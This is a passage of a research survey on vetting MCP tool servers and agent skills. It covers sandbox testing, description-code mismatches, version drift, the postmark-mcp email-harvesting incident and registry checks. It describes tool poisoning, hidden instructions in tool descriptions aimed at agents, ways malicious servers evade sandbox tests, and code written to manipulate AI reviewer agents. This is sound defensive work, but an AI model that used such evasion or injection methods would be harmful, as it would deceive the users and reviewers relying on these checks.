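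A remote server's code is hidden from the start, so the publisher of a remote Notebox could begin copying notes to a third party without changing the tool list. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in the official registry on 22 August 2026, of which 49.7% offered only a remote address. Kraishan's census found remote addresses in a smaller share of records, but it counted every published version separately.

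Finally, tools that are harmless on their own, such as Notebox's file reader and another server's email tool, can combine into a toxic flow. A scanner on the user's computer can check the servers installed there, but a registry's operators do not know which servers a user will combine. With 24,135 servers, there are about 291 million possible pairs.

### What no program can decide

Even a scanner with the complete source code faces a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. An example is whether a program will at some point send the user's notes to a stranger.

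A perfect checker cannot exist. For any calculation, someone could write a version of Notebox that performs the calculation and then, if it ever finishes, sends the notes to a stranger. This version misbehaves only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect checker could tell whether any calculation would ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. It does not establish how often a scanner must be wrong about the servers people publish, many of which are short and ordinary. A scanner can also answer "don't know". A registry that rejected every server it could not prove safe would admit no harmful servers but would reject many harmless ones. A registry could also accept only programs written in a restricted form that makes the question answerable.

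The theorem also doesn't rule out observing or blocking an action. To stop Notebox from contacting an unknown address, the computer only needs to detect the attempt as it happens. Some runtime checks are very simple. For instance, Acharya and Gupta point out that a host can check a tool's definition against the approved hash before every call.

### How dynamic analysis works

Dynamic analysis requires getting the server to run, and many servers fail at this step. Afsar randomly picked 400 local servers that the registry lists as npm packages and launched each once, without supplying credentials or making repairs. Only 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange with the test program. Of the rest, 150 failed to do so, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. Some failures may have been temporary, and repairs like those used for MCPZoo can fix others. But anyone certifying servers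 by running them would often need the publisher's help.

Next, the tester isolates the server, usually in a container. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that adjusts the server's file paths to fit the container and logs every web request the server sends. The tester can also plant fake secrets. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, put unique invented values in files and environment variables, which are settings that often hold passwords. If one of these values turns up in a tool's output, the tester knows where it came from.

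The tester then calls the tools. Tan and colleagues' system reads each tool's input schema and fills in simple values. It puts a recognisable marker in text fields and the path of a planted file in fields for file locations. It skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they delete, write or run something, so it would call Notebox's `read_file` but not a tool named `delete_note`.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* takes a more aggressive approach and sends the server inputs designed to break it. For the vulnerable version of Notebox, such an input might be a file name with a harmless command hidden in it. If the command runs, the tester has demonstrated the flaw instead of inferring it from the code.

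While the server runs, a monitor records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. The monitor in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* runs in the kernel, the part of the operating system that handles such requests from every program. It therefore works for servers written in any programming language, and disguising a server's code does not hide its actions from the monitor.

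The last step is to compare the record with the server's purpose. Notebox should open files in the notes folder, but it has no obvious reason to read the user's login keys. To make this comparison, Huang and colleagues infer which files each tool should reach. They then run a malicious request and a harmless control request, using dummy credentials, to test whether the tool returns a file outside that scope.

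Tan and colleagues tried 100 server repositories and completed a first scan of 35. They then retested 33 of these with more targeted calls, and in 12 a test value reached output that a model would read. These 12 servers did not necessarily leak secrets, because a file reader that returns a planted file is working as intended, and the count can include tools that merely repeat their input.

The dynamic analysis in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* flagged all nine of the study's deliberately vulnerable servers, including the seven JavaScript ones that its static analysis had missed. However, five of the nine received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their problems ranged from outdated packages to hidden instructions. The monitor may have detected activity common to these servers rather than their flaws. The test included no harmless servers, which could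 have shown whether this was the case.

### Tools that do not do what they describe

Comparing a server's behaviour with its stated purpose works only if that purpose is stated accurately. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with source code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.93%), which belonged to 775 servers (35%). Another 2,170 tools had no description.

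The method does not run the servers. For each tool, it collects the main function, the functions it calls, and any sensitive operations such as web requests. It then asks a language model both whether the description matches the code and whether it conflicts with the code. A model tends to agree with whichever possibility it is asked about. On 400 hand-labelled tools, the first question alone found only 47% of the mismatches, while the second found all of them but raised many more false alarms. When the two answers differ, the model considers the reasons for both and makes a final decision.

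Shi and colleagues report a precision of 96% and a recall of 97% for the full method. That recall is too high as an estimate for all the tools, because the method had flagged half of the 400 sampled tools. It missed mismatches in five, or 2.5%, of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample. If that rate held for all 15,123 unflagged tools with descriptions, the method would have missed about 380 mismatches. Its recall would then be roughly 83%, and about 13% of the tools with descriptions would have a mismatch.

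Most of these cases look more like carelessness than malice. In the most common type, 35% of cases, the description promised something the code did not do. A quarter involved undeclared side effects, which are more worrying. One tool offered to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed to ask for the user's approval before placing an order on a cryptocurrency exchange, but its code placed the order without asking.

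Existing scanners flagged few of these tools. Of the 197 confirmed mismatches among the 400 tools, Snyk's Agent Scan flagged 50 at medium severity or higher, and MCP-Shield flagged 21 at that level. Neither scanner was designed to find mismatches, and some alarms may have been about something else in the tool. Shi and colleagues also rebuilt MCPDiff, an earlier method for comparing descriptions with code, and it flagged 90.

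A scanner with the source code can catch some deception before a server runs. But if honest developers often leave actions out of their descriptions, an undeclared action in a sandbox is weak evidence of malice. A tester who treated every such action as an attack would accuse many honest developers.

### Tests on internet-facing servers

A tester cannot put a remote server in a container, but can send it requests and study the answers. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources, including public certificate logs and server directories, and confirmed 640 MCP servers on the internet during July 2026. Padilla then tested 414 of them with 34 modules, of which 21 interact with the live server and 13 examine its metadata. The study defines ten categories of problem:

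| Category | What the tests look for | Servers with a finding (of 414) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Instructions hidden in definitions, or definitions that change | 47 |
| Insufficient access control | Powerful tools that anyone can call | No count |
| Prompt injection through output | Results that can carry instructions to the model | 22 |
| Resource manipulation | Access to files outside the intended folder | 24 |
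| | Requests that the server can be tricked into making | 29 |
| Schema bypass | Inputs that break the tool's own rules | 31 |
| | Malformed protocol messages that the server accepts | 52 |
| Command injection | Inputs that run as commands or database queries | 38 |
| Sensitive data exposure | Passwords or access tokens in answers | 18 |
| Authentication deficiencies | Missing or weak login | 380 |
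| Denial of service | Requests that overload the server | No test |
| Supply chain | Signs of risky dependencies | 14 |

Padilla left out the denial-of-service tests because they could have disrupted working servers. The published results also don't include a separate count for insufficient access control.

In Padilla's most prominent result, 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access through a login. A server without OAuth can still require an API key or another kind of token, so this figure doesn't show how many were open to everyone. In one of the four measurement runs, Padilla found that 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials. The 91.8% probably overstates the share of all internet-facing servers that lack OAuth, because Padilla tested only servers that could be reached without logging in.

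Most of the other counts are unconfirmed. Padilla checked the stronger findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers, but did not measure the precision or recall of the modules. The 47 findings of tool poisoning therefore do not show that 11% of the servers were attacking their users. The study has a single author, so nobody else checked which findings were real.

The confirmed cases show how a tester can find a flaw without seeing any code. Padilla sent one server's document search tool a search term containing a fragment of database code. The answer was much larger than usual, which showed that the database had run the fragment. In another case, Padilla asked a document-processing server to fetch an internal address where cloud computers keep their credentials. The answer took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that led nowhere, so Padilla concluded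 that the server could reach the internal address. A delay is weaker evidence than a returned credential, but retrieving a credential would have been unethical.

Padilla argues that source code analysis alone would not have revealed these flaws. That seems too strong for the database flaw, since a scanner that traces input through code looks for this kind of mistake. The main advantages of live testing are that it works when the source is unavailable and that it tests the server people actually use.

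### How much a sandbox run adds

The best measurement of what execution adds to a static scan comes from a study of agent skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* tested its own method on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The method combines static findings, a sandbox run and a group of AI agents that weigh the evidence. It had a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.08, compared with 0.91 and 0.55 for Cisco's skill scanner in its default configuration.

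In the sandbox, an AI agent tries to use the skill for up to 300 seconds. The agent's rules forbid dangerous actions, such as sending out real credentials or running unknown programs from the internet. If the skill calls for such an action, the agent skips it and records the instruction. Other software logs the programs that run, network traffic and file changes.

The researchers also gave the agents that reach the verdict different combinations of evidence:

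| Method | Malicious skills found (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's content only | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 |
| Content and both kinds of evidence | 68 | 5 |
| Cisco's scanner, default | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |

Sandbox evidence improved both recall and the false positive rate. Static findings alone made the agents much more reluctant to call a skill malicious, so they missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. But when added to the sandbox evidence, static findings helped the agents catch five more malicious skills without any additional false alarms.

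Some of the improvement may come from using a stronger model rather than from watching the skill run. The sandbox agent was Claude Opus 4.8, while the agents that reached the verdict used two smaller Qwen models. The sandbox agent read the skill's instructions and recorded the ones it refused to follow, so the "sandbox evidence" included a stronger model's judgment of the text. The comparison with Cisco's scanner has a similar problem, because the scanner used the smaller of the two Qwen models as its language model.

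The choice of samples also favours the sandbox. Half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from MalSkillBench, a benchmark that accepts generated samples only if they show their expected behaviour when run in a sandbox. Attacks that stay hidden during tests are therefore likely to be underrepresented.

Even with these results, the combined method would produce many false alarms in a registry. Among 10,000 items, 20 of them malicious, it would catch 17 and wrongly flag about 830, for a precision of 2%. One of its false alarms was a skill for looking up research. Its documentation had users install a vendor's program with a command that downloads and runs a script, and the skill sent an API key to the service that required it. The sandbox evidence scored below the threshold for malice, but the agents gave the skill a risk score of 92 out of 100.

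### What a sandbox run misses

A sandbox run shows only what a server did on that occasion. A malicious Notebox that sends out notes containing "password" will look harmless if none of the test notes contains the word. If a server misbehaves at random on one call in 1,000, a test of 20 calls has about a 2% chance of catching it. The tester would need about 3,000 calls for a 95% chance. A publisher who chooses the trigger can make detection much less likely, for example by having the server wait until a date after the test.

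Short tests are especially likely to miss delayed changes or harm. Padilla's test looks for tools that change during a session by reading the tool list, then reading it again 30 seconds later or after one tool call. The weather tool that changes after its third call could pass. *The Devil Wears Markdown* warns that some skills may need particular inputs, credentials or outside services to do harm. The study ran each skill in the sandbox only once, so it does not show how much the evidence would vary between runs.

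Precautions that protect the tester also hide some of the server's behaviour. If the sandbox agent refuses to run a downloaded program, it records the suspicious instruction but not what the program does. Tan and colleagues' system avoids tools that might change something, which are often the ones that can do the most damage. It also searches for planted values only as text or in simple encodings, so a server could evade it by encrypting them. Tan and colleagues therefore treat an observed leak as evidence, but do not take the absence of one as proof that the server is safe.

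A tester cannot record which files a remote server opens or where it sends the data it receives. The server could also recognise the tester's account or IP address and behave well only for the tester.

### Enforcing permissions while the server runs

A system that enforces permissions doesn't need to predict what will trigger an attack. AgentBound, a system by Bühler and colleagues, uses permissions modeled on those for Android apps. Each server comes with a manifest, a file listing the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the internet. When the server starts, the user approves the details, such as which folder it may read and which addresses it may contact.

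A component called AgentBox then runs the server in a container that has no access by default. AgentBox exposes only the approved folders and settings, and a firewall blocks any address that has not been approved. The server's code does not need to change. Notebox's manifest would list permission to read and write files, but not to use the network. If a malicious version tried to send notes to its publisher, the connection would fail, no matter what triggered the attempt.

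Bühler and colleagues used AI agents to write manifests for 296 popular servers and asked the developers of 96 of those servers to check the results. 74% of the developers did not respond, and the reported accuracy of 80.9% appears to come from 17 accepted manifests and four rejected ones, which gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 92%. In a separate check on 48 servers, 28 of the generated manifests matched the researchers' handwritten ones exactly. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would stop part of a server from working but would not expose the user to more risk.

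According to the manifests, about 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. A server with both permissions can leak files unless the user restricts it to particular folders and addresses.

To test the protection, Bühler and colleagues first wrote a server that tried to steal a private login key. AgentBox prevented the theft, either by blocking the network or by keeping the key out of the container. They then examined 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections and reported that AgentBox could stop all the attacks in eight, some in a ninth, and none in the other five. It stopped the Google Maps server with the disguised address, for example, because the firewall allowed only Google's address.

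These tests assume that the permissions are right. The researchers prepared or checked the manifests themselves, and a tester approved the details. An ordinary user who wants to get on with a task might give Notebox access to the whole disk.

AgentBox slowed servers only slightly, adding about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to operations such as reading a file. But the working version controls only files, environment variables and network connections, and does not yet offer finer control of devices such as cameras and microphones. It also installs the server's package before turning on the network restrictions, so malicious code that ran during installation could still contact its publisher.

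AgentBound cannot stop a server from misusing access that the user has granted. One of the five servers it failed to stop was supposed to tell the time, but its description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different server. That other server was allowed to make transfers, so AgentBox did not block the redirected ones. It would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp either, since that package needed permission to send email.

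Acharya and Gupta propose additional rules for such cases. A host could refuse to let an agent send email after it has read a private file, or it could label data by source and restrict where that data may go. They have not implemented their design, and they acknowledge that labels are hard to maintain once a model has summarised or reworded the data. A container on the user's computer cannot enclose a remote server, but rules in the host could at least limit what an agent sends to one.

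## How long does a scan result stay true?

A scan result can be out of date within hours if the publisher releases a new version, or it can stay accurate for months if the server doesn't change. About 12% of the entries in the official registry change within 30 days, and a small group of servers accounts for most of the changes. Even an unchanged server needs another scan eventually, because people keep discovering flaws in old code.

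### What changed between versions

For the registry census, Kraishan compared consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, which gave 37,160 transitions. The comparison covered each server's short description, packages and remote addresses. A server can appear in several rows of the table.

| What changed | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 4,547 | 51.1% |
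| Any silent change | about 3,612 | 40.6% |
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different hostname | 370 | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. Any edit to a description counts, even a spelling correction. About 90% of the servers with silent drift had edited descriptions, so the 40.6% mostly reflects how often publishers edit text.

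The 370 servers that moved to a different hostname are more worrying, because a user's data may now go to a different company. Kraishan considers this the closest thing to a rug pull that registry data can show, but expects most of the moves were routine. Registry data doesn't show whether a move was routine or a takeover, and the protocol does not notify people who have already installed the server. The 4.2% understates how common such moves are among remote servers, since many of the 8,900 had no remote address to move.

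The other 59% of the registry's servers had published only one version, so there was nothing to compare. Of all 21,643 servers, 21% had changed at least one of the three items.

### Changes that the registry does not record

The registry's version records contain no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. As Bharti (2026) points out in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, the descriptions in the census are blurbs for people browsing the catalogue, and the registry limits them to 100 characters. The model instead reads text that the server sends when a host requests its tool list. The publisher of Notebox, the invented note-taking server, could therefore add a hidden instruction to the description of `save_note` without changing anything in the registry.

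The census therefore cannot show how often tool definitions change. Kraishan recommends that the registry store the definitions with each version, and that hosts ask for the user's consent again when a server moves to a new hostname. Shen and colleagues note that MCP does not require a cryptographic check on a server's identity or content.

A tool's behaviour can also change while its definition and version number stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) recorded the responses of 59 tools from 16 published servers and repeated the calls over eleven weeks. Seven tools later responded differently, even with the servers' versions pinned. Three of the seven changed after the same versions were reinstalled, which may have brought in newer copies of other packages. A different response can be harmless, for example if a tool looks up information that has changed. But checking only the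 hashes of the tool definitions would miss all changes of this kind.

### How quickly entries change

Among the servers in the census that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. That conclusion is too strong if the time is measured from first publication, as it appears to be. If so, the figure shows that many publishers correct a new listing on its first day, which doesn't affect someone who installs the server three months later.

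Bharti's measurements are more useful to someone who already has a scan result. They come from 120 snapshots of the official registry between 30 April and 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. Of the servers present at the start of a 30-day period, 11.9% changed some part of their entry during it, and 3.3% changed their description. Three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed in the 89 days.

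On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each server were equally likely to change on any day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 36%

This is three times the measured share. The calculation overestimates because the same servers change repeatedly, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. A month-old scan of a server's registry entry will usually still match the entry, but for the servers that change most often, a scan may be out of date within a week.

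### Silent drift and severe findings

Kraishan also tested whether servers with silent drift had more high-severity findings, using the 6,699 servers that had several versions and available source code. The comparison uses odds, which are the number of servers with a severe finding divided by the number without one:

odds ratio = odds among servers with silent drift / odds among the others = 2.96

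The 95% interval runs from 2.56 to 3.42, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The odds ratio of 2.96 applies to the odds of a severe finding, not its probability. If 10% of the servers without silent drift had a severe finding, their odds would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.96 gives odds of 0.33 for the drifting servers, which is a probability of about 25%, or about 2.5 times as high.

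The result shows an association, not a cause. Rewriting a description does not put a security hole in the code, and Kraishan suggests that careless development may lead to both. The kind of server may matter too. A remote server has an address that can change, and the most common severe finding, network access without authentication, is a greater concern for servers that accept connections. In the census, severe findings appeared in 9.3% of servers without a remote address, 12.3% of those using the current type of remote connection, and 44.2% of those using an outdated one. Older servers also had more findings, and they have had more time to change. The odds ratio does not adjust for any of these differences.

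The findings are also unconfirmed, and many are false alarms. Silent drift is an easy way to choose which servers to examine more closely, since anyone can see it in the registry, but it doesn't show that a particular change was harmful.

### The postmark-mcp incident

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. Its developers had put an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm, according to a security alert from Postmark. In September 2025, someone else copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

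Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first release, version 1.0.0, to 15 September. That release and those that followed, up to version 1.0.15, were clean. On 17 September, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that put the publisher's address in the BCC field of every email. Version 1.0.18, the last that Snyk noted, came out the same day and still contained the line.

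Koi Security reported the attack on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Koi Security had already contacted the developer, who deleted the package from npm without replying. Copies already on users' computers continued to forward email until someone removed them.

According to Snyk's dates, all the clean releases came out within about two days, so few users can have had much experience with the tool before it turned malicious, although Koi Security describes it as one that developers had come to rely on over many versions. The number of victims is also uncertain. The Hacker News reports 1,643 total downloads, and Koi Security estimated that about 300 organisations were affected by assuming that a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use.

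An accurate scan of version 1.0.15 would have found no hidden copying, and it would have been out of date within two days. What a scan of the later versions could have found depends on the type of scan:

| Check | Up to version 1.0.15 | Versions 1.0.16 to 1.0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | No sign of the attack | No sign of the attack |
| Database of malicious packages | No entry | No entry until 26 September |
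| Comparison with the previous code | No hidden copying | A new line with a fixed outside address |
| Test email in a sandbox | Only the intended recipient | A second, hidden recipient |
| Publisher's identity | Not Postmark | Not Postmark |

The table's second row is OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. A scanner that relied on this database would have passed version 1.0.16 on 25 September and rejected the same files two days later.

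The code that Snyk published shows that the server shuts down without a Postmark access token, so the sandbox test would have required a Postmark account or a convincing imitation of the service. The server also sent the hidden address inside its normal request to Postmark, so a monitor that logged only which websites the server contacted would have recorded nothing unusual.

A check of the publisher's identity could have flagged the package on the first day, before there was any malicious code to find, but it would have shown only that Postmark had not published it. Many honest developers publish servers for other companies' products, so a registry that blocked every such package would lose a lot of useful ones.

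### Takeover of abandoned listings

A server can also change hands without its original publisher doing anything wrong. Many registries store only a link to a GitHub repository. If the owner deletes or renames the account, a stranger may be able to claim the old name and put different code where the listing points. The old scan result would then appear beside code the scanner never examined.

In mid-2025, Li and Gao searched four registries for listings that a stranger could take over. They found 212 whose owners had deleted their accounts, leaving the account names available to strangers, and another 304 that were open to takeover because the owners had renamed their accounts. Together these are about 1% of the 52,539 listings in the four registries, though the same server may appear in more than one. Li and Gao did not report that anyone had taken over any of these listings.

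Researchers found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had accidentally published in setup examples on the registry mcp.so. Five still worked. A thief with such a token could change a server's code under the real owner's name, so a check of the publisher's identity would not detect the change.

A registry can reduce the danger by testing its links regularly and suspending listings that no longer lead to the original repository. Existing users of a local server are at risk only when their host downloads the server again, because until then they run the copy they already have.

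### Pinning a version

The simplest protection for a local server is to pin it to an exact version, such as postmark-mcp 1.0.15, in the user's configuration. The host then runs that version until someone changes the setting. Pinning to a hash is stricter because a hash identifies the exact files. A complete pin also fixes the version of every package the server depends on.

With a remote server, the user can pin only the address, because there is no file to compare with a hash. Kraishan recommends that hosts remember the hostname from the first connection and warn the user if it changes. This would catch a server that moves, as 370 in the census did, but not new code at the old address.

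Pinning also delays security fixes. If someone finds a flaw in Notebox's PDF library and the developer releases a corrected version, users without a pin may get it at the next launch, while those with one remain vulnerable until they update the pin. Accidental flaws are much more common than malicious releases, so a pin that nobody revisits could leave a user worse off than having no pin.

As a compromise, a company could wait a fixed period before adopting a new version. The malicious version of postmark-mcp was eight days old when Koi Security's report appeared, so a two-week wait would have kept it out. But the wait helps only if someone else examines the release in the meantime, and urgent fixes would need an exception.

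### Hashing definitions and testing behaviour

Comparing hashes of tool definitions works for both local and remote servers, because both send their definitions to the host. A host can block a tool whose definition has changed since the user approved it, but this would not have stopped postmark-mcp, where only the code changed.

Some services offer to monitor tool definitions for users, but listing a server is much easier than monitoring it. *Dominion Observatory* sends alerts when tool names, descriptions or input formats change. By 24 October 2026, it had indexed 47,565 projects but checked only ten server addresses.

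ProbeID tests a tool's behaviour instead. When someone first approves a tool, ProbeID records the tool's responses to a set of test calls. Before a later use, it repeats a secretly chosen subset of these calls and compares the new responses with the old ones. It ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and does not approve a tool whose responses differ too much. In a test with an AI agent, this reduced the tasks affected by altered tools from 15 out of 16 to 9.

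The method detects a change in behaviour only if the test calls trigger it. In the same study, two altered tools always passed because none of the recorded calls did. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot detect theft that leaves the tool's responses unchanged. For example, the malicious postmark-mcp returned an ordinary confirmation that the email had been sent, with no mention of the hidden copy.

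### Rescanning every release

A registry could scan every new release before offering it to users, but the workload would be considerable. Schipper (2026), who operates the scanning service MCP Observatory, reports in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* that the 74,101 servers it covered on 6 September 2026 had published an average of 3,657 releases a day over the previous 30 days. The service also counted 418 new repositories with MCP servers per day, and the monthly number of new repositories rose from 2,539 in February to 12,621 in August.

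A pattern scanner could handle 3,657 releases a day, or one every 24 seconds. AI-Infra-Guard is slower. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that it took ten minutes and $0.50 per scan, so scanning every release would cost about $1,800 a day, with 25 scans running at all times. People would also have to review the alarms, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of the releases would produce about 180 false alarms a day.

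MCP Observatory had fallen behind, with 43,583 current grades, 20,417 stale ones and 8,010 waiting for the analyser. A stale grade presumably describes an earlier state of the server, so more than a quarter of the grades did not describe what a user would install that day. Schipper deserves credit for publishing these counts, because users cannot tell whether an undated grade is stale.

In a test on registry descriptions, Bharti found that rescanning the servers that have changed most often in the past works poorly for an operator with limited capacity. Rechecking 5% of servers this way caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and about 10% when newly listed servers were counted too. Only 5% of servers had ever had a description change before, so the operator soon had no past changes to rank the rest by. About half of the changes came from servers too new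 to have a history.

Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly scanning the whole registry. This would take little work, because only about 39 descriptions a day changed during the last 30 days of the study. But it covers only the short registry descriptions. Per server, MCP Observatory counted about 24 times as many releases as Bharti counted description changes, and any release could contain new code.

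Even a fast scanner can examine an outdated version. Bharti found that the data feeding one production scanner lagged behind the registry, so some of the scanner's verdicts were out of date when it issued them. SpiderRating promises in *How often are scores updated?* to rescan weekly, or immediately after a new commit (a recorded change to the source code). But a publisher can upload a new npm package without a matching commit, and the next weekly scan would then be an average of three and a half days away.

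### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a new scan even if nobody has noticed a change. This is useful for flaws that become known after the first scan, and for remote servers whose code outsiders cannot monitor. But a fixed period poorly matches how servers change. In Bharti's data, about 19% of entries had changed within 89 days, though this figure is less certain than the 30-day one. With a 90-day limit, roughly a fifth of results would be out of date before they expired, while most of the others would expire even though the entry had not changed.

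A 90-day limit would also have been far too long for postmark-mcp. A clean result from 16 September would have stayed valid until 15 December, almost three months after the package became malicious. A registry can avoid this by having each result expire on a set date or when the package first changes, whichever comes first. For a remote server, the registry can respond only to changes it can see, such as a new address or a different tool list.

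## What do registries check before they list a server?

The official MCP registry checks that a publisher controls the name a server uses, and leaves others to inspect the code and tool descriptions. Companies that run their own catalogues check more, but their checks vary widely. One reviews source code, for example, while another mostly reviews tool definitions and never sees the code.

### Proving control of a name

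The developer of Notebox, the invented note-taking server, can log in with a GitHub account and publish under that account's name. A company can use its internet domain instead. It creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private, and publishes the other in the domain's DNS records (the public settings that direct traffic to a domain) or in a file on its website. At login, the publisher's software signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the published key.

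According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, only the owners of a GitHub organisation can publish servers under its name. Previously, any member could publish a server under the organisation's name or overwrite an existing one.

A thief with a developer's GitHub token, like those exposed on mcp.so, can still pass the check. The token doesn't need permission to read or change code, because the registry uses it only to confirm which account it belongs to.

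The check would have helped users of postmark-mcp somewhat. The impostor could not have registered a name based on Postmark's domain, but could have listed the same package under a personal GitHub name ending in "postmark-mcp", and a user who read only the end of the name would have noticed nothing wrong.

### What the official registry leaves to others

The registry's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work. Spam includes multiple submissions of the same server under different names, and servers that only return marketing text. But the Model Context Protocol moderation policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation", since the registry is a community project with little capacity to moderate. The maintainers rely on package stores such as npm, and on downstream catalogues such as GitHub's MCP Registry, to moderate in more depth.

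The maintainers made this choice while designing the registry. Socket, a security company, quotes one of them, Antanavicius, as saying they would start by leaving source code concerns to the package stores. They postponed source code scanning and measures against tool poisoning to later versions. The registry is still in preview.

Under this division of labour, package stores cannot check about half of the registry's servers, which offer only a remote address and no package. Package stores are also a poor place to catch tool poisoning in the other half, because a poisoned description is just text inside a program until a host passes it to a model.

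The maintainers also seem to have trouble enforcing the rule against servers that don't work. Many of the local servers that Afsar launched never completed the opening exchange, and a test at submission would presumably have caught some of them.

Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks users who find a malicious server to report it to the package store and then open an issue on the registry's GitHub page. If the maintainers agree, they set the server's status to "deleted", but its metadata normally stays available to downstream catalogues. Model Context Protocol recommends that these catalogues keep their copies of each status up to date. A catalogue that never refreshes its copy would continue to offer the server.

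A Model Context Protocol code change described in February 2026 lets publishers mark their own servers as deprecated or deleted, for instance after a rebrand or because of a security flaw. A "deleted" status therefore doesn't always mean that the maintainers found a problem, and a catalogue that wants to warn existing users has to find out why the server disappeared.

### Docker's review of code changes

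Docker makes software for running programs in containers, and its catalogue offers tool servers as containers. Docker builds many of these containers itself from the developers' source code. The entry for each server built this way must now name a specific commit by its hash (Docker, 2025). Automated checks reject entries without a commit hash.

If Notebox were in this catalogue, Docker would build it from the named commit, sign the result and attach the commit's hash. A user could then confirm that the container came from the code the reviewers saw. When Docker introduced the catalogue's labels, it explained that publishers can also supply containers they have built and maintain themselves. The commit rule does not cover these.

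Every night, a program looks for newer commits in the developers' projects and opens an update request for each server that has one. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then read the changes and write a report with a risk label. A critical finding blocks the update, high and medium findings produce warnings, and anything lower passes. In December 2025, people still read every report, but Docker planned to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the criteria. If the thresholds stayed the same, a change the agents rated as high risk could then reach users without anyone reviewing it.

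The code under review can contain text meant to manipulate the agents. Docker therefore runs them in containers without direct internet access, gives them a read-only copy of the code, and keeps its passwords elsewhere. It accepts only two files from them, the report and a list of labels. These precautions stop a manipulated agent from stealing secrets or altering the code, but it could still label a malicious change as low risk, which is what an attacker would most want.

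Docker reports that the agents found several real flaws, all of them mistakes in program logic, and nothing malicious. Malicious servers are so rare that this result would be expected whether or not the agents can recognise one. Docker reasonably argues that its method suits attacks like postmark-mcp, because a review of changes would show the reviewer the one added line. The method would work less well against the fake exchange servers, because they downloaded part of their harmful code after launch and that part would not be in any commit.

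The catalogue also uses an icon to show which of two publisher trust levels a server has, "known publisher" or community. Docker reviews the code in both cases, so the icon shows a server's origin, not how carefully anyone examined it.

### Microsoft's requirements for Windows

Windows has an on-device registry, which is a list on each computer of the tool servers that agents can find and use. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) lists five requirements that servers would have to meet to appear in it:

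| Requirement announced in May 2025 | In the preview |
|---|---|
| Signed code | Yes, under the default policy |
| Tool definitions that cannot change while the server runs | The server's manifest must include its tool list |
| Security testing of the server's interfaces | Not among the documented requirements |
| Package identity, which ties the program to a registered Windows package | Yes |
| Declared privileges | Yes, under the default policy |

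The right-hand column combines Microsoft's description of its default security policy with its developer documentation. Microsoft had warned that the requirements might change. In May 2026, its overview still described the registry as prerelease software, so the final rules may differ from those in the preview.

Of the five requirements, only the missing one would have involved testing what a server does. The others establish who published it and what it declares. Microsoft expected the five together to prevent attacks like tool poisoning, which seems too optimistic. A fixed tool list would stop the weather tool from changing its description after the third call, but a publisher could put a hidden instruction in the list from the start and sign it. The signature would help afterwards by letting Microsoft revoke the server.

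Isolation gives users more protection than these entry requirements. Microsoft (2025) announced in November that servers in the registry would run in a secure environment by default, with all communication passing through a Windows gateway component. According to the developer documentation, an isolated server runs under a separate account and cannot read the user's files or credentials without permission, but it can use the internet.

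However, the permission to read files belongs to the host, not the server. If a user lets Notebox open documents, every other server in the same host can open them too. A currency converter from a malicious publisher could then read the user's tax return and send it elsewhere, even though the user never agreed to give the converter any files. AgentBound's manifests would avoid this problem because they set permissions for each server.

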